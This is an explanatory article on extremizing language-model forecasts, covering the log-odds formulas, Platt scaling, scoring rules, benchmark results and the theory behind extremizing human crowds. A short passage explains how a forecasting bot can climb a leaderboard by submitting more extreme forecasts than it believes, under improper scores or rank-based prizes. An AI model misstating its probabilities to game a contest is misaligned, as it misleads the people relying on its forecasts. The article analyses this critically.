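# Extremizing language model forecasts after the fact, and what it shows about the models' probabilities

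## What is extremization, and how do forecasting bots apply it?

Extremization means moving a probability forecast away from 50%. For example, a forecast of 70% might become 81%, and one of 30% might become 19%. Researchers who study human forecasting apply it to the pooled judgments of crowds. More recently it has spread to forecasting bots, which ask a large language model how likely a future event is. The bot takes the model's probability, extremizes it with a short formula and submits the result to a tournament or benchmark. Extremizing has often improved accuracy scores.

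The improvement needs explaining because the formula uses no information about the question. It adjusts a given probability the same way whether the question is about an election or a bond index. If this reliably helps, the original probabilities were off in a predictable direction, and the reason for that affects how to interpret any probability a language model gives.

### From a question to a submitted forecast

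Metaculus runs a forecasting website and regular tournaments for bots. It reports that 173 bots competed in its spring 2026 tournament on 297 scored questions, such as whether OpenAI would file for a stock-market listing before 15 March. Metaculus also enters very simple bots of its own. According to its results for the second quarter of 2025, these bots do one internet search, give the model the same prompt five times and submit an aggregate of the answers.

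The prompt contains the question, the rules for deciding the answer, a summary of recent news and today's date. The model must write down how much time is left, what happens if nothing changes, and one scenario for each answer. It must end with the line "Probability: ZZ%", where ZZ is the model's *stated probability*. A *run* is one complete pass of a model on a question, which produces one stated probability. The *ensemble mean* is the arithmetic average of the stated probabilities from several runs, though some bots take a median instead. The *submitted forecast* is the number the bot finally enters, after any averaging and adjusting.

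Stronger bots tend to put more work into each stage. The AIA Forecaster, from a laboratory at the investment firm Bridgewater, is a useful example because *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes the whole sequence, including the final adjustment. One of the test questions, posed as of 21 July 2024, was whether an index of US corporate bonds would be higher on 20 August than on 21 July.

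The system starts ten agents on such a question, each by default a copy of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The agents work separately. Each chooses its own search queries, reads the results, decides what to look up next, and ends by giving its reasoning and a probability. Their answers can differ a lot, since one agent may miss an important article while another relies on the wrong base rate (how often events of that kind happen). In one run on the bond question, an agent found that the index rises in about 61% of months, started from an estimate of 62%, considered some things that could go wrong, and answered 60%.

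The system then averages the ten stated probabilities, and a supervisor agent may replace this mean. The supervisor reads the ten pieces of reasoning, identifies where they disagree, runs searches to settle the disagreements, and gives an updated probability with high, medium or low confidence. The update replaces the mean only if confidence is high. The searches seem to matter. When Alur and colleagues had a model only read all the forecasts and write a combined one, the result was less accurate than the plain average, and the model's reasoning showed that it relied too heavily on outliers.

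In the last stage, the system extremizes its forecast with a coefficient of √3, or about 1.73. If its forecast on the bond question were also 60% before this stage, it would submit 67%. The index did rise, so extremizing would have made this forecast more accurate.

### What the scores measure

One question settles nothing, of course, and benchmarks average a score over hundreds. The commonest is the Brier score. If pᵢ is the forecast on question i, and oᵢ is 1 when the event happened and 0 when it did not, then over n questions

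Brier score = (1/n) · Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25. On the bond question, a forecast of 60% scores 0.16 and a forecast of 67% scores 0.11.

The log score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. It is 0 at best and has no lower limit. A forecaster who says 95% and turns out wrong gets ln 0.05, about −3.0, and one who says 99.4% and turns out wrong gets about −5.1. Their Brier scores are much closer, at 0.90 and 0.99. Metaculus' *Measuring the forecasting accuracy of AI* ranks models by a score built on log scores, while ForecastBench, the public benchmark on which Alur and colleagues test their system, uses variants of the Brier score. The same adjustment can therefore look safer on one leaderboard than on the other. Some builders also limit the penalty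 directly. The bot in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) clips each run's submitted probability to between 2% and 98%.

Both scores are *proper*, which means that a forecaster who believes the probability is 70% gets the best expected score by submitting 70%. So when extremizing improves a proper score over many questions, the extremized probabilities were better estimates than the stated ones.

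To see what exactly the adjustment repairs, it helps to split the Brier score in two. Put all the questions with the same forecast p into one group, and let f be the fraction of events in that group that happened. The average Brier score within the group is then

(p − f)² + f(1 − f)

The first term measures *calibration*, the agreement between forecasts and frequencies. It is zero if events given 70% happen 70% of the time. The second term does not contain p. It depends only on how the forecaster has sorted the questions into groups, and it is small if almost all the events in each group happened or almost none did. This sorting ability is usually called *discrimination*.

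Extremization gives every question in a group the same new probability and keeps the groups in the same order. Because the groups still contain the same questions, it can change the first term but not the second.

Suppose a bot states 70% on 100 questions and 80 of the events happen. The bot is *underconfident* on these questions, because events happened more often than its above-50% forecasts implied. Its score is 0.01 + 0.16 = 0.17. Extremizing with √3 turns the 70% into 81% and lowers the score to about 0.160, nearly the best that any single replacement for 70% could achieve. If only 70 of the events had happened, the bot would already have been perfectly calibrated, and the same adjustment would have raised its score from 0.21 to about 0.223. Moving 70% to 81% improves the score if such events happen more than about 76% of the time, which is the midpoint between the old and new forecasts.

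Real forecasts show the same split between calibration and discrimination. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) reports a test that adjusted the stated probabilities of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 using only Platt scaling, the general form of the adjustment. The average gap between forecast and frequency fell from 0.104 to 0.034, and the Brier score fell from 0.146 to 0.129. Discrimination stayed at 0.723 on a standard measure, the chance that an event that happened had received a higher forecast than one that did not.

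### The formula

Adding a fixed number of percentage points would be a poor way to extremize, since a forecast of 95% would soon run past 100%. The usual method works on a stretched scale. The odds of an event are p/(1 − p), so 80% is odds of 4 to 1. The *log odds*, also called the logit, are the natural logarithm of that ratio:

logit(p) = log(p/(1 − p))

On the log odds scale, 50% is 0, 70% is 0.85, 30% is −0.85, and 0% and 100% are minus and plus infinity. Extremizing means multiplying the log odds by an *extremizing coefficient* α greater than 1. A coefficient below 1 would pull the forecast towards 50%.

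To return to a probability one applies the inverse function, the sigmoid, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). The adjusted forecast is therefore p′ = σ(α · logit(p)). Papers on human forecasting often write the rule in another way:

p′ = p^α / (p^α + (1 − p)^α)

The two are the same. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by p^α gives 1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^α). Since (1 − p)/p equals e raised to the power −logit(p), this is 1/(1 + e^(−α·logit(p))), which is σ(α · logit(p)). In terms of odds, the rule raises them to the power α. With α = √3 it has these effects:

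| Stated probability | Log odds | Log odds × √3 | After extremization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | −0.85 | −1.47 | 0.187 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 |
| 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.70 | 0.669 |
| 0.70 | 0.85 | 1.47 | 0.813 |
| 0.80 | 1.39 | 2.40 | 0.917 |
| 0.90 | 2.20 | 3.81 | 0.978 |
| 0.95 | 2.94 | 5.10 | 0.994 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 7.96 | 0.9997 |

Extremization shifts forecasts around 75% the most in percentage points. Near certainty, the shift is small in percentage points but large in odds. For example, a 95% forecast goes from odds of 19 to 1 to about 164 to 1. No forecast crosses 50%, so if the model starts on the wrong side of 50%, extremization makes the error worse.

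*Platt scaling* is slightly more general. John Platt introduced it in 1999 to turn the raw scores of a classifier into probabilities, and it adds an intercept β to the slope:

p′ = σ(α · logit(p) + β)

With β = 0 this is plain extremization, which Alur and colleagues use but call Platt scaling. A negative intercept lowers every forecast and so corrects a model whose probabilities are too high overall. Setting β to (1 − α) · logit(b) leaves a base rate b unchanged and pushes other forecasts away from it, rather than away from 50%. An intercept can also move a forecast across 50%, which is presumably why the share of correct calls for Claude Sonnet 4 rose from 0.799 to 0.827 in the test above, even though the ranking of the questions did not change.

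With several runs there is a choice about where the averaging happens. The AIA Forecaster averages the probabilities and then extremizes the mean. Much of the literature on human crowds averages the log odds and multiplies that average by α. Alur and colleagues show that this second procedure is also Platt scaling, applied to a different kind of mean. Averaging logarithms amounts to taking a geometric mean, so the average log odds of n runs correspond to the probability

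g = G(p) / (G(p) + G(1 − p))

where G(p) is the geometric mean of the runs' probabilities for the event, and G(1 − p) that of their probabilities against it. The denominator makes the two sides add up to 1. Multiplying the average log odds by α then does to g what the formula above does to any single probability.

If three runs give forecasts of 0.60, 0.80 and 0.90, the geometric mean is 0.756 for the event and 0.200 against it, so g = 0.756/0.956 = 0.791. Extremizing with √3 raises this to 0.909. The arithmetic mean of the same runs is 0.767, which extremizes to 0.887. Using the geometric mean therefore makes the forecast slightly more extreme even before a coefficient is applied. Alur and colleagues kept the arithmetic mean because the log-odds recipe needs a set of forecasts to combine, whereas Platt scaling takes a single number, which is what the supervisor produces.

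### Fixing the coefficient or fitting it

A builder can choose α before seeing any outcomes. Alur and colleagues used √3, a value from a theoretical result on pooling forecasts from different people, to avoid tuning their system to the benchmark they were about to report on. An α of 2.27 would have scored best on that benchmark.

The other way is to fit α, and usually β, to resolved questions by finding the values that would have scored best. This requires data, and the result may not carry over to a different model or mix of questions. But a fitted slope above 1 also shows that the stated probabilities were, on the whole, too close to the middle on those questions, and its size indicates by how much. A fixed coefficient shows only whether applying it improves or worsens the score.

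Platt scaling does not always help. When Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) applied it to the forecasts of a bot built on GPT-5.1, a later OpenAI model, in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, the Brier score got 1.68% worse. Murphy fitted a slope and intercepts for a bot that runs Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro five times per question, and found no statistically clear improvement overall. He also tried a coefficient that could only moderate the forecasts, by falling below 1 when the five runs disagreed. Cross-validation, which tests each candidate value on questions held out from the fitting, set it to exactly 1, so it had no effect.

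### What could explain the gains

The simplest explanation is that language models are systematically underconfident, so events they consider likely happen more often than they predict, and events they consider unlikely happen less often. This would describe how their forecasts compare with outcomes, regardless of how the forecasts were produced.

Compression is the stronger claim that the model has a more extreme *credence* than it reports. A credence is a degree of belief that functions as a probability in the model's reasoning and choices. Alur and colleagues describe hedging, which they suspect comes from training on human ratings. The bond run that went from 62% to 60% is one of their examples.

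Another possibility is that the single runs are fine and averaging them makes the forecast too moderate. A mean of several probabilities can never be more extreme than the most extreme of them, and extremizing might only reverse the effect of averaging.

The standard argument for extremizing the forecasts of human crowds is different. Each forecaster has only part of the available information, so a group that pooled its evidence would often be more confident than the average of its members. It is far from obvious that this argument applies to ten runs of one model, all with access to the same search tools.

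## How much does extremization help, and when does it hurt?

Most published gains from adjusting language model forecasts after the fact are between 0.006 and 0.017 Brier points. On the 498 ForecastBench questions that Alur and colleagues used to test the AIA Forecaster, OpenAI's o3 alone scored 0.1221 and a panel of superforecasters (people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments) scored 0.1110. A gain of 0.006 would close about half of that gap, which is a lot for a formula that ignores the content of the question. The gain is not dependable, though, as the loss with GPT-5.1 showed.

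### The AIA Forecaster results

The plain average of ten runs scored 0.1140 on the 498 questions. Alur and colleagues then compared several adjustments, some with the coefficient fixed at √3 and others fitted to outcomes. For the fitted ones, they used either the same 498 questions, leaving out each question in turn and scoring the forecast for it, or an older question set that Halawi and colleagues released in 2024.

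| Adjustment | Fixed at √3 | Fitted on the same questions | Fitted on the older set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | 0.1076 | 0.1071 | 0.1104 |
| Averaging log odds, then extremizing | 0.1085 | – | – |
| Isotonic regression | – | 0.1097 | 0.1134 |
| Linear regression | – | 0.1119 | 0.1125 |

Isotonic regression can fit any curve that never reverses the order of two forecasts, while linear regression fits a straight line.

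Every adjustment in the table improves on the unadjusted score of 0.1140. Platt scaling with a coefficient of √3 lowers the score by 0.0064, or 5.6%, and fitting it to the benchmark itself lowers the score by only another 0.0005. Fitting it to the older questions keeps about half of the improvement. Isotonic regression, which can fit the quirks of a particular dataset more closely, keeps very little.

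So a builder who used an adjustment fitted to the older questions would have done worse here than one who used √3 without looking at any outcomes. The two sets may contain different kinds of question. Many of the older questions may also have resolved before o3's training data ended. If o3 had learned some of the answers in training, its probabilities on those questions would relate to outcomes differently from its probabilities for future events, and an adjustment fitted to the older questions might not work for future ones.

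It is not entirely clear which forecasts were extremized to get the score of 0.1076. Alur and colleagues describe it as the result of extremizing the arithmetic mean, which would make 0.1140 the right baseline. But they also give 0.1076 as the score of the complete system, including the supervisor's revisions, and the supervisor's output scored 0.1125 before extremization. If 0.1076 is the complete system's score, extremizing improved the score by 0.0049 (4.4%) rather than 0.0064. The comparison with log-odds averaging would then also be unfair, because the supervisor did not revise that method's input. If both descriptions are right, the supervisor's advantage disappeared after extremization. The best summary of the effect is therefore probably "4% to 6%". The paper reports no significance test for this step.

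Alur and colleagues also tried a range of coefficients on both the system's forecasts and the superforecasters' median forecasts. The best coefficient was 2.27 for the system and 1.72 for the superforecasters. The system with a coefficient of √3 still beat the superforecasters with their best coefficient. Extremizing improved the human forecasts too, so a gain from it doesn't have to be due to anything specific to language models.

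The difference between 2.27 and 1.72 is weaker evidence than it may look. The paper gives no confidence interval for either number, and the extra 0.0005 from fitting suggests that the Brier score is nearly flat around the best coefficient, so a few different outcomes could have moved the optimum a long way. Using 2.27 on new questions would also be riskier than using √3, because it turns a forecast of 95% into 99.9% rather than 99.4%. Alur and colleagues publish the before-and-after comparison only for these 498 questions, and not for their 1,610 questions from prediction markets, on which the complete system did worse than the market price.

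### Leaked answers and unadjusted opponents

Extremization can change who wins a close comparison, so it matters whether both sides receive it. Metaculus (2026) discusses an early case, in which Phan and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety claimed in 2024 that their bot forecast better than experienced humans. On 177 questions from Metaculus, the bot scored 0.0999 and the human crowd 0.0952, where lower is better. Platt scaling improved the bot's score to 0.0934 and put it ahead, but Phan and colleagues did not adjust the crowd's forecasts. Metaculus adds that Halawi, in an informal check, could not reproduce the result on a different set of questions.

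Phan's test was also a backtest, in which the bot forecast events whose outcomes were already known. A backtest works only if the bot cannot find those outcomes, which is hard to guarantee with ordinary search tools. When Alur and colleagues used a search service to look up the share price of the fashion company Tapestry, with a cutoff date of 21 July 2024, it returned a price from July 2025. The price came from a live display on an otherwise old page.

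Leakage makes a forecaster look better than it is, and it can do the same for extremization. Suppose an agent finds a strong hint about the outcome but still forecasts only 80%. Nearly all such forecasts will be on the right side of 50%, so moving them to 92% will improve the score nearly every time. On real future events, where the agent can't find such a hint, 80% might have been about right.

Alur and colleagues tried to measure leakage by using a language model to look for signs of leaked information in the search results. They estimate that about 1.65% of results contained leaks. In a manual check of 502 cases, the detector found 16 of 25 leaks and raised 65 false alarms. Removing every flagged response raised the Brier score only from 0.1159 to 0.1161, and assigning 50% to every question with five or more flags raised it to 0.1166.

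These checks left out the supervisor and the extremization step, so they do not directly limit how much of the 0.0064 gain could be due to leakage. But even when a forecast is on the right side of 50%, extremizing by a factor of √3 improves its Brier score by at most about 0.058. To produce the whole gain, leaks would have had to supply the right answer on more than a tenth of the questions, assuming that extremizing did nothing for the rest. That seems unlikely given how little the score moved in the checks, but leakage may not be so limited for every model. When the same researchers ran OpenAI's open-weight model OSS-120b on their prediction-market questions, 17% of its queries leaked information, which affected 57% of the benchmark.

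### Live forecasts

Forecasts made before the outcome is known avoid this problem. The AIA Forecaster scored 0.1002 on 64 live markets, against 0.1111 for the market price, but Alur and colleagues do not report its score without extremization.

Metaculus has more direct evidence from its tournaments. Fitting Platt scaling to bot forecasts from two quarters improved the Brier score by 0.016 on binary questions (p = 0.00052) and by 0.005 on multiple-choice questions. The quarters are labelled only Q1 and Q2, but they are presumably from 2025, because Wilson and Bash, who analysed Q1 2025 for Metaculus, report that multiple-choice questions first appeared that quarter.

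An improvement of 0.016 is large compared with the AIA Forecaster's, but it does not show that the bots needed extremizing. The fitted slope may have been below 1, and the intercept may account for part of the gain. The calibration part of the Brier score is a squared error, so correcting forecasts that are off by about 13 percentage points improves the score by roughly 0.016 whether they were too extreme or too cautious. For example, if a bot forecasts 80%, the correction helps as much when 67% of the events happen as when 93% do.

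The slope and intercept would answer this question, but Metaculus doesn't report them in its synthesis, and its list of analyses includes no separate post on the fit. Nor does Metaculus say in the synthesis whether the improvement was measured on forecasts outside the data used for fitting, or what the bots scored beforehand.

Metaculus nevertheless rates the evidence for Platt scaling as strong, citing this analysis, Phan and colleagues' results, and the AIA Forecaster's. That evidence seems to justify recalibrating a bot on its own record, but it is less convincing as a reason to extremize, because the two results for which the direction of the adjustment is known both come from backtests.

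Claude Sonnet 4's similar gain of 0.017 also came from an adjustment with an intercept, so we can't attribute all of it to the slope.

### A loss with a newer model

The clearest negative result comes from Yuan and colleagues, two of whom work at the laboratory that built the AIA Forecaster. They tested GPT-5.1 with web search on ForecastBench questions released between 10 May and 5 July 2026, after the model's training data ended. Of these, 243 came from prediction markets and 1,344 from datasets such as economic statistics and share prices. The overall score gives the two groups equal weight.

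Extremizing with √3 worsened the Brier score from 0.1517 to 0.1542 and made the forecasts for an event and its opposite less consistent.

Yuan and colleagues were developing a way to reconcile forecasts on related questions, and extremizing by √3 was one of the simpler methods they compared with it. Their significance tests compare each method only with the new one, so they do not show whether the loss of 0.0025 from extremizing could be due to chance. Many of the dataset questions also repeat the same question with different resolution dates, and the outcomes of these repeats tend to be correlated, so the 1,344 questions provide less evidence than the same number of independent questions would. It is safer to conclude that extremizing did not help here than that it certainly did harm.

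One passage in the paper refers to extremizing an "ensemble mean", but another describes the starting forecast as a single run. The scores suggest it was a single run, because the unadjusted score of 0.1517 is exactly the score of one run per question, while the average of ten runs scored 0.1417.

This is one important difference from the AIA Forecaster, which averages ten runs and has a supervisor check them. A single run contains random error that averaging would partly cancel, and extremizing can magnify that error. The models also differ, and the questions are two years apart. The newer study also used stricter search settings, which excluded pages updated after the question's release date as well as pages first published after it. This should remove some of the leaks that Alur and colleagues found.

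The wording of the prompt could also matter. Yuan and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that it was a well-calibrated forecaster and that its score would penalize overconfidence. Overall, this did not have the effect one might expect, which is to make the model more cautious and extremization more useful. Neither study varies these factors one at a time, so there is no good way to tell which of them matters.

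Newer models may need less correction, but the evidence is not enough to show it. The larger gains come from older models, and Murphy found no clear benefit for Gemini 3.1 Pro. However, the newer models also answered different questions in different systems, and there are only two negative results.

Yuan and colleagues also found that multiplying every probability by the same factor below 1 lowered the Brier score from 0.1517 to 0.1498. This makes forecasts below 50% more extreme and forecasts above 50% less so. The improvement suggests that GPT-5.1's probabilities may have been too high overall. If so, a symmetric push away from 50% would have made its high forecasts worse, and a negative intercept might have helped more than a slope above 1. However, the improvement is small, and Yuan and colleagues did not test it for significance.

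### How large an error justifies the adjustment

The same coefficient can help in one study and hurt in another because it pays only when the original forecasts were off by enough. Take a group of questions on which a forecaster says p, and suppose that a fraction q of the events happen. Replacing p with p′ changes the group's average Brier score by

(p′ − q)² − (p − q)² = (p′ − p)(p′ + p − 2q)

The discrimination term drops out. The change is negative, and hence an improvement, if q is above the midpoint (p + p′)/2 when p′ is higher than p, or below it when p′ is lower.

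For the log score, moving from p to a higher p′ helps if

q · ln(p′/p) > (1 − q) · ln((1 − p)/(1 − p′))

The left side is the average benefit from events that happen, and the right side is the average cost of those that do not. With a coefficient of √3, the two rules give these thresholds:

| Stated probability | After extremization | Frequency needed, Brier score | Frequency needed, log score |
|---|---|---|---|
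| 0.60 | 0.669 | 0.634 | 0.635 |
| 0.70 | 0.813 | 0.756 | 0.759 |
| 0.80 | 0.917 | 0.858 | 0.866 |
| 0.90 | 0.978 | 0.939 | 0.948 |
| 0.95 | 0.994 | 0.972 | 0.979 |
| 0.99 | 0.9997 | 0.995 | 0.997 |

Extremizing can therefore improve the score even when the new probability is wrong. If events given 70% happen 77% of the time, extremizing to 81% improves the score, but 77% would have improved it more. The adjusted forecast can overshoot the true frequency by almost as much as the original fell short and still score better.

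A gain from extremizing with a coefficient of √3 does not show that √3 is the best coefficient. Suppose the true log odds are some multiple of the stated log odds. Multiplying the stated log odds by √3 improves the expected Brier score if the true multiple is above about 1.34 for a stated 70%, or above about 1.25 for a stated 90%. The ideal coefficient could therefore be 1.4 or 2.5.

Extremizing with a coefficient of √3 made GPT-5.1's forecasts worse, which shows only that √3 was too strong for those forecasts taken together. The model could have been overconfident, well calibrated, or even underconfident. If the ideal coefficient were 1.2, for example, events given 70% would happen about 73% of the time, so the model would be underconfident, but √3 would still make its forecasts worse. To find out whether any extremization would have helped, we would need to try smaller coefficients or fit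 one.

A benchmark score combines the gains and losses from all the groups of forecasts, and groups with many questions and large moves affect it most. In the AIA Forecaster's results, the biggest improvements came from forecasts between 60% and 80%, followed by those between 20% and 40%. The average score could improve even if forecasts above 90% got worse. Their loss would barely change the Brier score, because the formula moves these forecasts by only a few percentage points.

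### Confident mistakes and caps

The log score penalizes those few percentage points much more severely. The earlier move from 95% to 99.4% improves the Brier score by about 0.0025 if the event happens and worsens it by about 0.085 if it doesn't, so one failure cancels about 35 successes. Under the log score, the same move gains 0.045 with each success and loses 2.11 with each failure, so one failure cancels about 47.

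The ratios are fairly similar, but the size of a single loss differs more. Under the log score, one very confident error can outweigh a long run of good forecasts.

Metaculus ranks the bots in its tournaments by the sum of their peer scores. On a binary question, a bot's peer score is 100 times the difference between its log score and the average log score of the other participants. Extremizing a forecast from 95% to 99.4% therefore lowers the bot's score by about 211 points if the event doesn't happen. In the spring 2026 tournament, the winning bot scored 5,442 points on 288 questions and beat the runner-up by only 149, so one such miss would have lost it first place.

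Many bot makers therefore cap their forecasts, never submitting a probability above some maximum or below some minimum. After its autumn 2025 tournament, Metaculus surveyed 39 bot makers, 29 of whom had won prizes. It reports that 38% of the winners used caps, including 47% of the top 15 winners and 29% of the bottom half. Among winners, capping had a correlation of 0.48 with tournament score (p = 0.005), the strongest for any practice in the survey.

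This evidence is only suggestive. There were 29 winners, so the 47% is seven of 15 bots and the 29% is four of 14. The survey also asked about many practices, so some would probably correlate with success by chance, and bot makers who use caps may be more careful in other ways.

However, the argument for capping does not depend on the survey, because bots sometimes fail for reasons that have little to do with the difficulty of the question. Metaculus lists misread questions, invented facts and old news, and bot makers repeatedly mention bots that treat an open question as settled and submit a near-certain forecast. The maker of one leading open-source bot traced an 80-point loss on one question to a mistake about units.

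Suppose a bot misunderstands 2% of questions, and on those the answer it favours is right only half the time. Even if it is always right when it understands the question, its best forecast is 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 0.5 = 99%. Under Metaculus' scoring, going from 98% to 99.9% gains 1.9 points when the bot is right and loses about 300 when it is wrong. Unless a bot's 99.9% forecasts have a long record of being right, the cap is probably the better choice.

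Extremization can be combined with a cap, so that middling forecasts become bolder while the cap limits the damage from the most confident ones. But with a factor of √3 and a cap of 98%, every stated probability above about 90% becomes 98%, so the submitted forecasts no longer distinguish an event the model considers 91% likely from one it considers 99% likely. If that distinction was useful, the cap reduces the model's discrimination, which extremization alone would preserve.

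### When the contest itself rewards boldness

So far the aim has been the best average score under a proper scoring rule. If a contest rewards something else, extreme forecasts can help even when the original probabilities were perfectly calibrated.

The average absolute error, |p − o|, between a forecast p and an outcome o is an example of an improper score. If the true probability is q, the expected error is q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p, which equals q + p(1 − 2q). When q is above 50%, this falls as p rises, so a forecast of 100% minimizes it. A forecaster who believes 70% expects an error of 0.42 from forecasting 70% and only 0.30 from forecasting 100%. On a leaderboard that used this score, extremizing would look like an improvement for almost any forecaster that was usually on the right side of 50%.

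Prizes for the highest rank can have a similar effect even if the score is proper. In a contest with one question, for example, 100 bots might all believe 70% and submit it. Another bot with the same belief would tie them for first place by submitting 70%. If it submits 99% instead, its expected log score falls from −0.61 to −1.39, but it has a 70% chance of winning outright. The gamble makes sense because the bot gets nothing extra for a good second place and no penalty for finishing last.

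A bot that extremizes too much is less likely to win a contest by luck when there are more questions. Suppose two bots start with perfectly calibrated forecasts of 70% on every question, but one extremizes them to 81%. The events are independent, and the bot with the higher total log score wins. The extremizing bot has a worse expected score regardless of the number of questions, but it wins about 38% of ten-question contests, because it wins whenever at least eight of the events happen. It wins about 11% of contests with 100 questions and only about 1% of those with 300.

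Metaculus ranks bots by their total score over several hundred questions, which gives some protection against lucky gambles. This does not entirely remove the incentive to gamble, because questions are often related and a bot can make extreme forecasts on only a few of them. With 173 bots competing, at least one gamble is also more likely to succeed. A high leaderboard rank is therefore poor evidence that a bot's extreme forecasts reflected the real probabilities. Comparing the average proper score of the same forecasts before and after extremization gives better evidence.

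## Why are human crowd forecasts extremized?

Researchers extremized the forecasts of human crowds before anyone built bots on language models. Their main reason was that averaging forecasts doesn't add together what the forecasters know. The average can therefore be too moderate even when every forecaster makes perfect use of what they know.

*Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2022) illustrates this with a coin of unknown bias. The coin lands heads some fixed fraction of the time, and every fraction from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Two experts each see one flip, and neither sees the other's. They then forecast whether the next flip will land heads.

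After h heads in n flips, the correct probability that the next flip lands heads is (h + 1)/(n + 2). This is 1/2 before any flips, and an expert who sees one flip land heads should say 2/3. If both experts see heads on their separate flips, the average of their forecasts is also 2/3, but someone who had seen both flips would say 3/4.

Each expert is calibrated. Over many such coins, when a given expert says 2/3, the next flip lands heads two thirds of the time. But the average of their forecasts is underconfident. It is 2/3 only when both flips landed heads, and then the next flip lands heads three quarters of the time.

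The expected Brier score is 0.250 for always forecasting 50%, 0.222 for one expert, 0.213 for the average and 0.208 for someone who has seen both flips. Averaging achieves eight ninths of the possible improvement over 50%. Extremizing the average by multiplying its distance from 50% by 1.5 achieves the rest, because it turns 2/3 into 3/4 and 1/3 into 1/4.

If n experts each see a different flip, the correct multiplier is 3n/(n + 2), which is 2.5 for ten experts. If all ten had seen the same flip, the correct multiplier would be 1, and any extremizing would make the forecast worse.

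### Why averaging loses confidence

The problem extends beyond coins. *Combining probability forecasts* (Ranjan and Gneiting, 2010) proved that any weighted average of two or more differing calibrated probability forecasts is uncalibrated and not sharp enough. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (Satopää and Ungar, 2015) extended the result to forecasts of quantities, such as economic growth.

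The proof is short. Let μ be the overall probability that an event happens, and let X be a calibrated forecast, which varies from question to question. Its expected Brier score is

μ(1 − μ) − Var(X)

A forecaster who always says μ scores μ(1 − μ), and a calibrated forecaster improves on this by exactly the variance of the forecasts. Now take two calibrated forecasts, X₁ and X₂, and let M be their average. The expected Brier score of M is

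μ(1 − μ) − Var(M) − ½ · E[(X₁ − X₂)²]

The last term is half the average squared difference between the forecasters' probabilities. If they ever disagree, M scores better than any calibrated forecast with the same variance could, so M cannot be calibrated.

Calibrating M means replacing each of its values with the frequency of events at that value. The result would score better than M, so by the first formula it must vary more than M. The average is therefore too close to μ. In the coin example, the variance of the average and the disagreement term are both about 0.0185, and 0.25 − 0.0185 − 0.0185 gives the 0.213 above.

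Taking the median instead of the mean would not solve the problem. Satopää and Ungar imagine a group of forecasters who all say 90% based on different evidence. The combined evidence would justify more than 90%, but the mean and the median are both 90%.

However, the theorem assumes that each forecaster is calibrated. If they are all overconfident, their average may be about right or still too extreme. The theorem also concerns the overall spread of the average, so it does not imply that every forecast should be made more extreme, and it does not give a coefficient for extremizing.

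### How much the group knows, and how much of it is shared

The right coefficient depends on how much the forecasters' evidence overlaps, which may not be clear from the forecasts alone. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2014), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, describe a basket that contains a fair coin and a two-headed coin. Someone draws one at random, and two forecasters estimate the probability that it is the two-headed one. Each sees one flip of the coin land heads and correctly says 2/3. The best combined forecast is 2/3 if they saw the same flip and 4/5 if they saw different flips. The two forecasts are the same in both cases, so the person combining them has to know or assume how much the evidence overlaps.

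Satopää and colleagues built a model in which forecasters' evidence can overlap by any amount. The event depends on a large pool of small pieces of evidence, some for it and some against, and it happens if their sum is positive. Each forecaster starts at 50%, sees the sum of one part of the pool, and gives the correct probability based on that part.

In the simplest version, every forecaster uses the same share δ of the pool, and any two forecasters have a fraction λ of their evidence in common. The model uses probit scores instead of log odds. The probit score of a probability p is the point on a standard normal curve that has p of the area to its left. Like log odds, it is 0 at 50% and infinite at certainty. The best combined forecast from N forecasters multiplies their average probit score by

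γ · √((1 − δ)/(1 − γδ)), where γ = N/(1 + (N − 1)λ)

The number γ is roughly how many separate bodies of evidence the group has. If the forecasters' evidence overlaps fully, γ and the whole multiplier are both 1, so the average needs no extremizing. With no overlap, γ equals the number of forecasters. The square root raises the multiplier further because a group that has seen more of the pool of evidence has less uncertainty left.

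If two forecasters both say 70%, the formula gives these combined forecasts:

| Evidence in common | Each has seen 20% of the pool | Each has seen 40% of the pool |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.7% | 96.5% |
| Half | 76.7% | 78.6% |
| All | 70.0% | 70.0% |

Adding forecasters helps little if they mostly know the same things. If ten forecasters have each seen 20% of the pool, with 90% of that in common, the multiplier is only 1.11. If they all say 70%, the combined forecast is 72%.

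Satopää and colleagues also compare the average probit score with the forecast of someone who has all of the group's evidence. Unless everyone has the same evidence, making the average slightly more extreme is more likely to help than to hurt. The fully informed forecast is not always more extreme than the average, though, because evidence that only some forecasters have may point the other way.

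The effect of shared evidence is hard to test with human forecasters, because nobody knows exactly what evidence each of them used. Satopää and Ungar instead used simple statistical models that predict the strength of concrete from its age and ingredients. They averaged the models' predictions and fitted a factor that multiplies the average's distance from the mean strength. When two models used entirely different inputs, the fitted factor was 1.70, and extremizing reduced the mean squared error on new data from 156 to 133. When two models shared half of their inputs, the factor was 1.44 and the error fell only from 177 to 170.

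The contrast was larger in a simulation with five forecasters. The fitted factor was 5.01 when they shared no evidence and 1.30 when they shared a lot. In the second case, the extremized average still had an error of 0.776, against 0.684 for the best possible combination. The best combination subtracts the evidence everyone shares to avoid counting it several times, which no single multiplier can do.

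### Random error is a separate reason

*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) gives random error in individual judgments as a reason to extremize, alongside missing information. Probabilities stop at 0 and 1, so someone who should say 90% can err much further downwards than upwards. These errors therefore pull the average towards 50% instead of cancelling out.

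Suppose the evidence supports 90%, and three forecasters who have all seen it say 67%, 90% and 98%. The first and last are off by about the same amount in log odds, in opposite directions, but the mean of the three is 85%. None of them is missing information. The mean is too low only because, near 100%, a downward error in log odds changes the probability more than an equal upward error.

The median of the three forecasts is still 90%, and so is the forecast from averaging their log odds. Baron and colleagues point out that random error does not bias the median in this way, and arguably does not bias the mean log odds either. Missing information affects the mean probability, the median and the mean log odds, because forecasters who know they lack some of the evidence will sensibly give moderate probabilities.

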